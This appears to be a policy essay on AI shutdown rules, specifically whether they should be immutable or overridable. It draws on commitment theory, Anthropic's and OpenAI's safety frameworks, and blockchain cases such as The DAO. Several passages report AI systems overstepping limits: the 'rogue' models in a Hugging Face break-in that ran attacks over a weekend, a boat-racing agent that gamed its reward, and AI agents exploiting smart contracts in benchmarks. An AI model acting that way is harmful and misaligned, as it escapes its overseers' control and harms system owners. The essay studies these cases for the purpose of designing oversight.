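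The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its example of self-binding from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Under Elster's definition, people bind themselves only if they set up some causal process in the outside world, and doing so must be easier than resisting the temptation would be later. A mere resolution doesn't count. By that standard, a company that publishes a promise but keeps the power to rewrite it has bound itself only to the extent that breaking the promise would harm it, for example by damaging its reputation.

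Elster grew more cautious about applying this to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he took up a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. A shutdown rule fixed today would likewise bind mostly people who had no say in it, including future boards, officials and customers.

Ulysses and the cocaine addict both need protection from a later self who judges worse. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a good policy can fail even if its makers' judgment stays sound. Their simplest example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is a flood plain. The government would prefer no houses there, but once they are built, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the government then pays for the levees.

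In the general version, people's early decisions $x_1$ depend on the policy $\pi_2$ that they expect later. Let $S$ be social welfare and $x_2$ people's later decisions. A planner who fixes $\pi_2$ in advance takes account of its effect on early behaviour, which enters the calculation as

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

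A planner who waits leaves this term out because $x_1$ has already happened by then. Unless the term is zero, waiting produces a worse policy than committing in advance, even though both planners have the same goals.

The same problem can undo a shutdown policy. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator promises to halt any AI system that passes a danger threshold. Leaving a dangerous system running means an expected loss to society of 6. Halting it means a loss of 2 if customers have kept fallbacks and 10 if they haven't, and keeping the fallbacks adds a loss of 1. If customers are certain of the halt, they keep fallbacks, the regulator halts the system, and the total loss is 3. If they know the regulator can back down, they can all skip the fallbacks, because a regulator choosing between losing 10 and losing 6 will let the system run. Society then loses 6, even though the regulator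 made the best available choice at every step. A binding rule leads to a larger loss, however, if customers don't believe in it and skip the fallbacks anyway, because the regulator must then halt the system at a loss of 10.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, not rules that nobody could ever change. They suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. On a blockchain, the equivalent would be a timelock with an emergency override.

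### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Anthropic employees treated this as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls them telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

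The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, drops the general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will wait until it matches their precautions. Semafor quotes a board member defending the new flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

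Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved ambiguous, because models could pass the quick tests of biological knowledge without giving strong evidence that the risk was high. It also cites an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that no company could manage alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

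*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) gives another reason. Reaching a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. With any shutdown rule, the heavier the consequences for the people bound by it, the less anyone should trust them to report that its conditions have been met.

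They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Critics reply that Anthropic benefited from people believing the promise was firm. Mowshowitz says that what remains is "no commitments, only statements of intent". An Anthropic researcher described the changes as a search for the firm commitments with the most leverage. Habryka answered that a company can't run that search by making firm commitments, because a commitment isn't firm if the company is only trying it out.

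The reversal is good evidence that promises are unlikely to hold when their makers can revise them. Anthropic dropped this one early, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, had not yet arisen. A rule that became irrevocable only once its trigger was met would therefore have come too late. But Habryka also called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Williams and Freund prefer honestly withdrawing a commitment to keeping one that nobody would follow. An unbreakable version would have held the company to terms that even some of its harshest critics considered a mistake. A defender of binding rules can answer that the mistake was to bind one company but not its rivals. A rule that stopped them all together, as Buterin's soft pause would, avoids that objection.

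### OpenAI and the "Critical" line

Anthropic changed its text. In OpenAI's case, the dispute was over whether a text that stayed the same applied to what had happened.

The Preparedness Framework rates a model's cybersecurity skills as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The rating also applies if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says it would then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate to that level.

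After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, several people argued that the models involved had already crossed this line. Nolan (2026) collected their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that, on a plain reading, the models had met them, since they had worked through a weekend trying one line of attack after another. But he thought OpenAI could argue that the flaws they exploited didn't cover "all severity levels", which might require something worse, such as control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the standard.

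OpenAI answered only indirectly. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, and that earlier models had rated one level lower. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. So OpenAI never gave that rating to the July models, including the unreleased one. Outsiders had no way to appeal, because under the framework an internal advisory group weighs the evidence and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

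OpenAI could also define the halt, since it lasts only until the company has specified the necessary standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical abilities and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI later announced stricter controls on the same day as its warning about Astra and paused only the work that didn't yet meet them. Whether that counts as halting further development depends on how generously one reads the framework's wording.

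Yet OpenAI did slow down, which is the best evidence against the claim that revisable promises fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and admitted to "great cost and delays". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, though by OpenAI's account the two-week pause followed the break-in and served to secure its training systems. People used their discretion to stop, but they also chose when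 to start again, and by 4 September the company had released Astra, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

### What immutable code has withstood

Blockchains offer the best evidence that people can make a rule nobody can override. Ethereum Classic exists because some operators refused to join the 2016 hard fork that reversed the theft from The DAO. In a declaration of independence that August, its supporters argued that Ethereum should keep its advertised promise of applications free from censorship and third-party interference. They also argued that once operators have reversed one transaction, they can no longer tell the next victim or government that they are unable to. A regulator who waived an AI shutdown for one deserving hospital would face the same problem when explaining to other customers why they didn't qualify.

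Ethereum Classic is still running, and on its ledger the thief kept the coins. But most users, developers and money went with the fork that reversed the theft. Ethereum Classic's history was also less permanent than its defenders hoped. In 2019 and 2020, attackers who controlled most of the chain's computing power replaced recent blocks and spent the same coins twice.

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide the trail of a payment, faced a more powerful opponent in the US government. Users deposit a fixed sum in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, proving that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The developers gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020. In August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, the Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts.

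Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allowed the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could alter them, remove them or keep anyone else from using them. The judges noted that North Korean hackers could still use the contracts despite the sanctions, but held that Congress had to fill any gap in the law.

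The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a federal judge in Texas declared them unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them. The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and a New York jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

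Supporters of a binding shutdown rule can take some encouragement from this, since even a government with strong reasons to act couldn't turn the code off. The legal precedent is narrower, because the court interpreted a single statute, which Congress could amend, and its reasoning depended on the contracts having no owner. AI chips and data centres do have owners, and a government can order them to remove a shutdown rule. Many people would also count it as a failure that nobody could stop North Korean hackers from using the contracts.

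### Automatic, or only hard to change?

Anthropic's reversal supports making a rule hard to change, but not making it automatic. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any pause came due, so a machine built to enforce the policy would have enforced the new version. Kydland and Prescott's argument also concerns how easily policymakers can change a rule, and it applies equally when a person carries out the rule. Schelling's point about lobbying applies to the power to cancel, since making a shutdown automatic doesn't make it less worthwhile to lobby someone who can cancel it. *Van Loon* likewise shows what happens when nobody controls a program, whether or not the program acts automatically.

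The OpenAI dispute is the main support here for automatic action, or at least for giving the decision to someone outside the company. Making the framework immutable would not have settled the dispute, because both readings relied on the same words. A condition precise enough for a machine to check would have given an answer, but "many hardened real-world critical systems" is much less precise than that. Automatic action also helps with the incentive that Williams and Freund describe, if someone outside the company supplies the measurement. The Denver clinic combined both features, since it did the testing itself and the patient could not get the letter back.

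Speed is another reason for automatic action, separate from distrust of one's later self. An AI system that attacks over a weekend may do its damage before anyone convenes a meeting. But the need for speed doesn't justify preventing people from reversing the shutdown on Monday.

Most of the arguments for making a rule hard to change don't require that nobody can ever override it. It would be enough to take that power away from the people under pressure, or to delay its use until the pressure has passed. Only the Ethereum Classic argument from precedent, that a single exception makes every later refusal a choice, rules out an override altogether.

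## The case for keeping the power to stop or amend the rule

People who want to keep an override argue first that a rule's authors can't foresee every case. Suppose a rule halts any AI model that begins breaking into hospital computers. Criminals lock a hospital out of its own records, and the hospital's engineers use a model to break back in. This meets the rule's condition, but stopping the model would be wrong. A person with authority over the rule could quickly see this and step in. If nobody has that authority, the model stops, because the authors never imagined that a hospital might need to break into its own computers.

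Adding an exception for hospitals would fix this case but open a new gap, since an attacker could pretend to be a hospital. Contracts between people also have gaps, but they mostly work because courts and the parties can fill them. Immutable code still produces a result in cases its authors left out, and no one can step in to change it. On this view, an override lets people fill the gaps in a shutdown rule, roughly as a judge does with a contract.

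### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call an agreement with no gaps a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines it as an enforceable agreement that fixes a worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hardly anyone can write one, because even if only 20 yes-or-no facts mattered, they would combine into 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different situations.

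A contract can also look complete when it isn't. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Read literally, it obliges the farmer to deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten, though neither of them meant that.

Some gaps come from a failure of imagination, and others from the cost of thinking through and drafting so many terms. Others exist because a court couldn't verify the relevant fact, which economists call non-contractibility. A shutdown rule has this gap from the start, which is why its trigger is only a stand-in for the danger. People also leave gaps on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a better-informed third party decide. This seems the most important reason for anyone writing rules about AI systems that don't exist yet.

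Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to reward functions, the formulas used to score an AI system's performance during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect points by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such mistakes in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

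"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. A vase that nobody mentioned now stands in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The person walks around it because she knows that her boss, a court or her own conscience would hold the breakage against her. Her contract includes an implied term against breaking vases. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible wouldn't solve the problem, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. A shutdown rule that stops a system whenever there is doubt has a similar weakness if patients depend on that system.

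Their remedy is to build AI that can consult outside norms, as the person does. A chip that counts operations can't do this, so somebody else has to supply the judgement. (That could be another AI system, but then the rule's authors would have to trust that one.)

Their paper is about rewards, so applying it to shutdown rules takes an extra step. It also supports overrides less than it first appears to. In the standard theory, someone must have authority over whatever the contract leaves open, and that authority should go to the party whose unwritten choices most affect the joint profit. For an AI system, that would often be the developer. But joint profit leaves out everyone outside the contract, the people a shutdown rule is supposed to protect.

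Formal authority may be of little use. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from the capacity to do so in practice. A regulator who can legally cancel a shutdown, but who learns about the system only from its developer, has little practical capacity to make that decision.

### Karnofsky's case for commitments that can change

Holden Karnofsky helped devise the type of policy that Anthropic loosened in 2026. He works on that policy at Anthropic, so he has an interest in the company's flexibility, but he has also spent longer than most people trying to make fixed commitments work.

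In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, he described if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help and that terrorists couldn't steal the model.

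Karnofsky wanted people to treat these commitments as prototypes, because many of the tests and protections might look ill-conceived after another year or two, and the worst risks might be ones nobody had thought of. He proposed that companies try the commitments out, outside auditors check them, and governments write into law the ones that had proved practical. In the meantime, a company could include an escape clause that let it stop complying if a rival that didn't follow the commitments was close to building more capable models. In the version he developed in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, a company using such a clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

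By February 2026 Karnofsky had become warier of rigid commitments. He argues that a commitment is only as good as its writers' ability to describe the right action in advance. A badly written one may force a company into a mistake, or into a huge expense for a small gain in safety, which could turn people against safety rules in general. His best evidence is Anthropic's experience. In May 2025 the company tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

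He doesn't rule out that a company should someday pause alone. But he doubts he could write down the conditions for doing so, because so much depends on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing. Economists would call these conditions non-contractible, and a machine couldn't check them.

He also thinks revisable commitments can work. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models far harder to trick into helping with weapons, because it set a demanding target that staff across the company could reach by working together. This is an insider's judgement, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Still, it is consistent with OpenAI's slowdown over Astra, which also happened under a policy the company could have rewritten.

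The most damaging reply is that if a company can revise its commitment whenever it likes, a pause depends on whether its leaders want one at the time. Karnofsky partly accepts this, acknowledging that flexibility to do the right thing is also flexibility to do nothing. An escape clause is better than a commitment the company can revise at will, because it states the exception beforehand and can force the company to announce that it is using it. But Karnofsky's clause would release companies at the worst moment. In a tight race, some rival is nearly always about to catch up, so nearly every company would have an excuse not to pause. In 2024 he hoped that the situation the clause described was not imminent. Less than eighteen months later, he thought some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

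Karnofsky could answer that he never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and his Carnegie paper does call for regulation and probably international coordination. A law that bound every developer would remove the excuse about rivals, but it would still be unclear where to set the threshold. That part of his argument still holds, and it is a good reason to let somebody correct the rule, though not a reason to give the company that power.

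### Article 36 and the duty to include a stop

European law already requires a way to stop some smart contracts. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers contracts that carry out agreements to share data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it binds vendors of applications that use smart contracts, as well as people whose work involves deploying them for others. They must control access, archive the code and the transaction data, and include a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. They must also keep the code consistent with the agreement it carries out, which makes the agreement the standard the code has to meet. The duty is narrow and would not cover a lending contract such as Aave's.

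Article 36 may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission objected that terms such as "robustness" lacked clear definitions, and that the duty to include a stop was "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers. The Council of the EU's compromise text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept this reasoning. In the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Brando Benifei accepted that the legal uncertainty needed attention, but wanted to keep minimum requirements so that these contracts stay secure and controllable.

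Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has since paused its own negotiations because of a split in its largest party group, as reported in *Digital Omnibus*, a December article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Article 36 remains law until both institutions pass the change.

The Commission's point about immutable ledgers is weaker than it sounds. Seneviratne examined nine blockchains and judged that all of them could support the EU's duty, though by different means:

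| Blockchain | How people can stop a contract |
|---|---|
| Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain | Pause switch, replaceable code or self-destruct function, if the developer included one |
| Cardano | Stopping conditions that the developer wrote into the contract |
| Solana | Replacing the program with a new version |
| Hyperledger Fabric | Administrators stop or remove the contract |
| Corda | Ending conditions in the contract, or an upgrade that all relevant parties accept |
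| IOTA | Contract responds to an outside signal, which can be an order to stop |
| Aptos and Sui | Explicit conditions in the contract's code |

Hyperledger Fabric and Corda are permissioned networks, where known organisations control who takes part, so an administrator can step in from outside the contract. Cardano and Solana, like Ethereum, have no such outside mechanism, so whoever writes the contract has to include a way to stop it before deployment. Ethereum's developers also removed most of the self-destruct function's effect in 2024. For contracts already running without a stop, Seneviratne suggests that a hard fork may be necessary. Whoever writes a shutdown rule would likewise need to decide, before releasing it, who can override it.

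Seneviratne also lists the drawbacks of a stop switch. Using it can trap users' assets, its keys attract attackers, and users may fear that the keyholders will abuse their power. She recommends clear criteria for using the switch, a way to restore service and assets afterwards, and perhaps insurance.

A switch on a smart contract halts its automatic activity. An AI shutdown rule is itself such a switch, so overriding it lets the AI continue. Article 36 is therefore a precedent for letting people halt an AI system by hand, alongside any automatic trigger, but it offers much less support for letting them cancel a shutdown.

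### Stop automatically, restart by hand

This difference suggests another position, which is that stopping a system should be easy and restarting it should be hard. A mistaken restart usually does much more harm than a mistaken stop. If a safe system stops, its users lose some hours or days of service, but restarting a dangerous system may cause harm that nobody can undo.

The position has four parts:

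- Automatic stopping. When the trigger condition holds, the system halts without waiting for anyone's approval.
- Human restarting. The system stays off until named people, preferably from outside the company, decide that it is safe to continue.
- Delays on loosening. A stricter rule takes effect at once, while a laxer one has to wait, perhaps for three months.
- Expiry dates. The rule binds everyone for a fixed term, after which its authors have to renew or replace it.

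These parts appear separately in other proposals. OpenAI is building automatic termination and wants an authorised person to approve restarts. The binding commitment that Petrie and colleagues describe has a fixed term. Seneviratne recommends that smart contracts have separate keys for pausing and unpausing, and that each key be changed after use. Someone who stole the pausing key could then interrupt a service but couldn't restart it. With a similar arrangement for AI, fairly many people could hold the power to stop a system, while restarting it might need several signatures.

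The position works best for training runs and for services with a fallback, and poorly for systems that people can't safely do without. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each day without the system causes society 1 unit of harm, and a disaster after a mistaken restart causes 1,000. A week-long review causes 7 units, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.7 percent chance of preventing the disaster. But if the system runs something vital and each lost day causes 200 units, the week causes 1,400. That is more than the disaster would cause, so the review isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to prevent the disaster.

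Letting humans restart the system is still an override. Defenders of binding rules will point out that investors can lobby whoever holds it, but those investors would be lobbying from a weaker position. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of renegotiation, the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. Here the system is already off when bargaining starts, and it stays off if the committee does nothing. Someone under pressure to avoid a shutdown would have to act openly and get others to sign.

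The delay on amendments that loosen the rule serves the same purpose, since nobody can use one to escape a shutdown due tomorrow. Somebody has to judge which amendments loosen the rule, though. Raising a threshold clearly does, but replacing one safety test with another could loosen or tighten it. The cautious course is to delay every unclear change.

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can last, but if the rule lapses on that date, opponents of even a good rule can wait and then block its renewal. The drafters could avoid this by keeping the old rule in force after its term ends, with a shorter delay on changing it. That protects less against a bad rule than letting it lapse would, so the drafters would have to decide which danger worries them more.

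Someone who wants a full override will object that none of this helps the hospital in the opening example, because the model still stops mid-emergency. The position can offer, at best, a restart procedure fast enough for emergencies, but a faster procedure is also more useful to people who want to evade the rule.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement between a rule nobody can override, a rule with a full override and the mixed design comes down to four questions:

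1. Can people write the rule correctly in advance? If they can, an override adds mostly temptation. If they can't, somebody needs the power to correct the rule.
2. Can anyone trust the measurements that trigger it? Exact code is no protection against false data, and a human override helps only if the human has better information than the machine.
3. Can a mistake or an attacker set off the shutdown? The mixed design is especially exposed here, since it makes stopping easy on the assumption that false trips are cheap.
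4. Is the rule safer with or without someone who can change it? The same person could repair a fault or, under threat or for a bribe, disable the rule.

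## Can the rule be written correctly in advance?

A rule that nobody can amend has to be right when it is released and stay right for as long as it is in force. The best-known example of code that was wrong at release is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that lost about a third of its money in June 2016, seven weeks after it went live.

### The DAO's withdrawal code

The DAO was a venture capital fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance, and the contract paid out the money. A startup called Slock.it wrote the software. By late May the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, roughly 15 percent of all ether and then worth about 150 million dollars. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) called it the largest crowdfunding event in history.

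Members couldn't simply take their money out. Anyone who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund, which meant making a formal proposal, waiting seven days and then moving their share into a new child fund that ran the same code. The money stayed there for another 27 days. According to Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, the function that carried out a split worked in this order:

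1. Look up the member's balance and calculate their share of the fund's ether.
2. Send that share to the child fund.
3. Pay the member any reward owed from the fund's investments.
4. Set the member's balance to zero.

The mistake was updating the balance last. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can run that contract's code, and the function making the payment waits until that code has finished. The thief joined the fund through a contract that responded to step 3 by requesting another split. This second request ran before the first had updated the balance, so the function calculated the same share and sent it again. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy.

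Here is how it would work in a small fund with 1,000 ether, 10 of which belong to the thief:

| Event | Thief's recorded balance | Ether in the main fund | Ether in the child fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| First request sends the share | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Second request, made during the first | 10 | 980 | 20 |
| Third request, made during the second | 10 | 970 | 30 |
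| All three requests finish | 0 | 970 | 30 |

If the function had set the balance to zero before sending anything, the second request would have transferred nothing, and the main fund would have kept 990 ether.

The thief took about 3.6 million ether, according to a later count by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued it at more than 60 million dollars. But the thief couldn't spend any of it for about 27 days, because the child fund's waiting period also applied to the thief. That gave Ethereum's developers time to organise the hard fork that reversed the theft.

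### Three weeks of warnings

On 26 May, before the theft, Mark and colleagues listed seven problems with the fund and asked its curators, who approved the addresses that could receive money, to stop all proposals until the problems were fixed. All seven concerned the design of voting and withdrawals, and none was the flaw that the thief used.

On 10 June, *Smart Contract Security* (Reitwiessner, 2016), a post on Ethereum's official blog, warned programmers that the recipient of a payment can call back into a contract before the contract updates its records. Within days, a user of The DAO's forum confirmed that the fund's code for paying rewards had this weakness. Slock.it posted a fix and announced that no funds were at risk. On 14 June, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that the fund's 23,000 voting members still had to agree to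 the changes. The theft came to light three days later. Daian found that the fund's programmers had already corrected the function the thief attacked, but the update wasn't yet in force.

Reviewers had found the general flaw and one instance of it, but they misjudged what it put at risk. They had considered the reward payment on its own, where a thief could only collect too much in rewards. The thief used that payment to repeat the split, which controlled the whole fund. An error in a shutdown rule built into chips could take much longer than three days to correct after it was found, and publishing a warning would also inform anyone who wanted to exploit the error.

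### Where the mistake was

During the theft, every node on the network ran The DAO's code exactly as written, but the code didn't do what its developers had intended. In *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), Buterin defined all theft from smart contracts as differences "between implementation and intent". He pointed out that if the code were the whole agreement, the theft would count as a donation.

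Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the day of the theft, questioned whether the word "hack" applied. Calling something a bug requires a specification, a separate and precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. The DAO had no specification, and its code had almost no comments explaining what the programmers intended. The thief had simply "read the fine print better than most".

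A specification would have helped with the theft, because the code plainly violated a one-sentence rule that everyone involved would surely have accepted: "No member can withdraw more than their share." It wouldn't have helped with the voting problem that Mark and colleagues identified, because there the code did what the programmers intended, but their plan had an effect they didn't want. Members who voted on a proposal couldn't leave the fund or sell their tokens until the vote closed. Someone who thought a proposal was bad was therefore better off leaving than voting against it, and bad proposals could pass for lack of opposition. The programmers had included this lock on purpose. Reitwiessner explains that without it, people could vote, transfer their tokens to another account and vote again.

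A shutdown rule could go wrong in either way. If a programmer has the controller record an alert as dealt with before it cuts the power, and the power cut fails, the controller will never try again because its records show that the job is done. The steps are in the wrong order, much as they were in The DAO, and a specification would expose the error. The rule that stops a hospital's AI model while engineers are using it to recover the hospital's records is the other kind of error, because the program would be doing exactly what its authors specified.

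### What audits and proofs can establish

In an audit, specialists read a contract's code, look for known weaknesses and try to break it. Projects hire firms to do this, and some also hold public contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026), one such firm, says it has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in more than 900 audits, or about eleven per audit. Many were presumably minor, but that is still a lot of mistakes in code that its developers thought was ready for inspection.

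An audit can find flaws, but it can't prove that none are left. According to Hacking Distributed, The DAO's programmers had asked the designer of Solidity, the language they were using, to review their code. Auditors also report flaws that aren't there. OpenZeppelin examined part of a published collection of serious vulnerabilities and found at least four that nobody could exploit. One of the supposed thefts depended on a subtraction going below zero, which current versions of Solidity don't allow.

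Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee. A programmer states a property that the code should have and proves mathematically that it holds for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Buterin suggested proving, for example, that a function always finishes, or that a trader who sends in one kind of token always receives either the agreed amount of another kind or a full refund. If someone had tried to prove that no member of The DAO could withdraw more than their share, the attempt would have failed, and the reason for the failure would have led them to the flaw.

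A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. In 2023, the token project SafeMoon lost $8.6 million because its function for destroying tokens didn't check who was calling it, so anyone could destroy other people's tokens. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 541 real attacks. A proof that the function destroyed exactly the number of tokens requested could have succeeded without revealing the problem. The missing requirement, that people may destroy only their own tokens, seems obvious now.

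A longer specification reduces this risk but can introduce bugs. Buterin argued that nobody can prove "fairness" as a theorem, and that a list of requirements long enough to capture it might contain a bug. He borrowed this point from AI safety researchers, who argue that human values are too complex to write down without leaving out some case.

For the example rule that cuts power when a model scores above a set mark, a proof could establish that the controller always sends the signal when the recorded score exceeds the mark. That proof would be valuable, but it would assume that the hardware works as described, and it couldn't show that a model just below the mark is safe or that the test measures the right skill. A limit on computing is easier to specify completely, because "more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations" leaves little room for interpretation, but it is a less direct measure of danger.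 Rule-writers who choose a trigger because they can prove things about it may end up with a program that correctly implements the wrong condition.

Since some mistakes will always get through, Buterin recommended limiting the damage they can do. He suggested waiting periods and expiry dates after which a contract's owner could step in. On the day of the theft, in *Critical Update Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), he also advised programmers not to put more than about 10 million dollars into one contract until the community had more experience. The equivalent for AI would be to run a shutdown rule on one small cluster for a year before building it permanently into every new chip. This trial should catch many programming errors. It would provide much less evidence of how the rule performs in a real emergency, since one might not occur during the trial.

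### AI agents that find flaws

Searching for flaws used to take scarce human experts, but AI agents can now do much of it for a few dollars per contract. In a study published for Anthropic in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025 and gave AI agents an hour to steal from simulated copies. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts, taking 550 million simulated dollars.

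Some models' training data might have included accounts of those attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' data ended. The three best models together broke into 19 of them and took up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that sum.

The researchers also tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in all. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars each, so a thief would barely have made a profit. But four days after the agents found one of these flaws, a real attacker independently found it and took about 1,000 dollars.

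EVMbench, a test that OpenAI built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits to measure both attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) reports that the best agent exploited 71 percent of the flaws in the attack part, compared with 33.3 percent for a model released six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI attributes part of the gap to the clearer goal in an attack, where the agent keeps going until it has the money. Agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

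For a short time there was reason to doubt these results. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reported tests of agents on 22 real attacks that took place after every model had been released. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but all 110 attempts to exploit them failed. Peng and colleagues concluded that agents couldn't replace human judgement. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had broken into all 12 contracts in a new test, within eight attempts at each, for 35 million simulated dollars. These attacks were also too recent to have been in the models' training data. The two tests used different contracts and conditions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it was no longer safe to assume that agents can't exploit new flaws.

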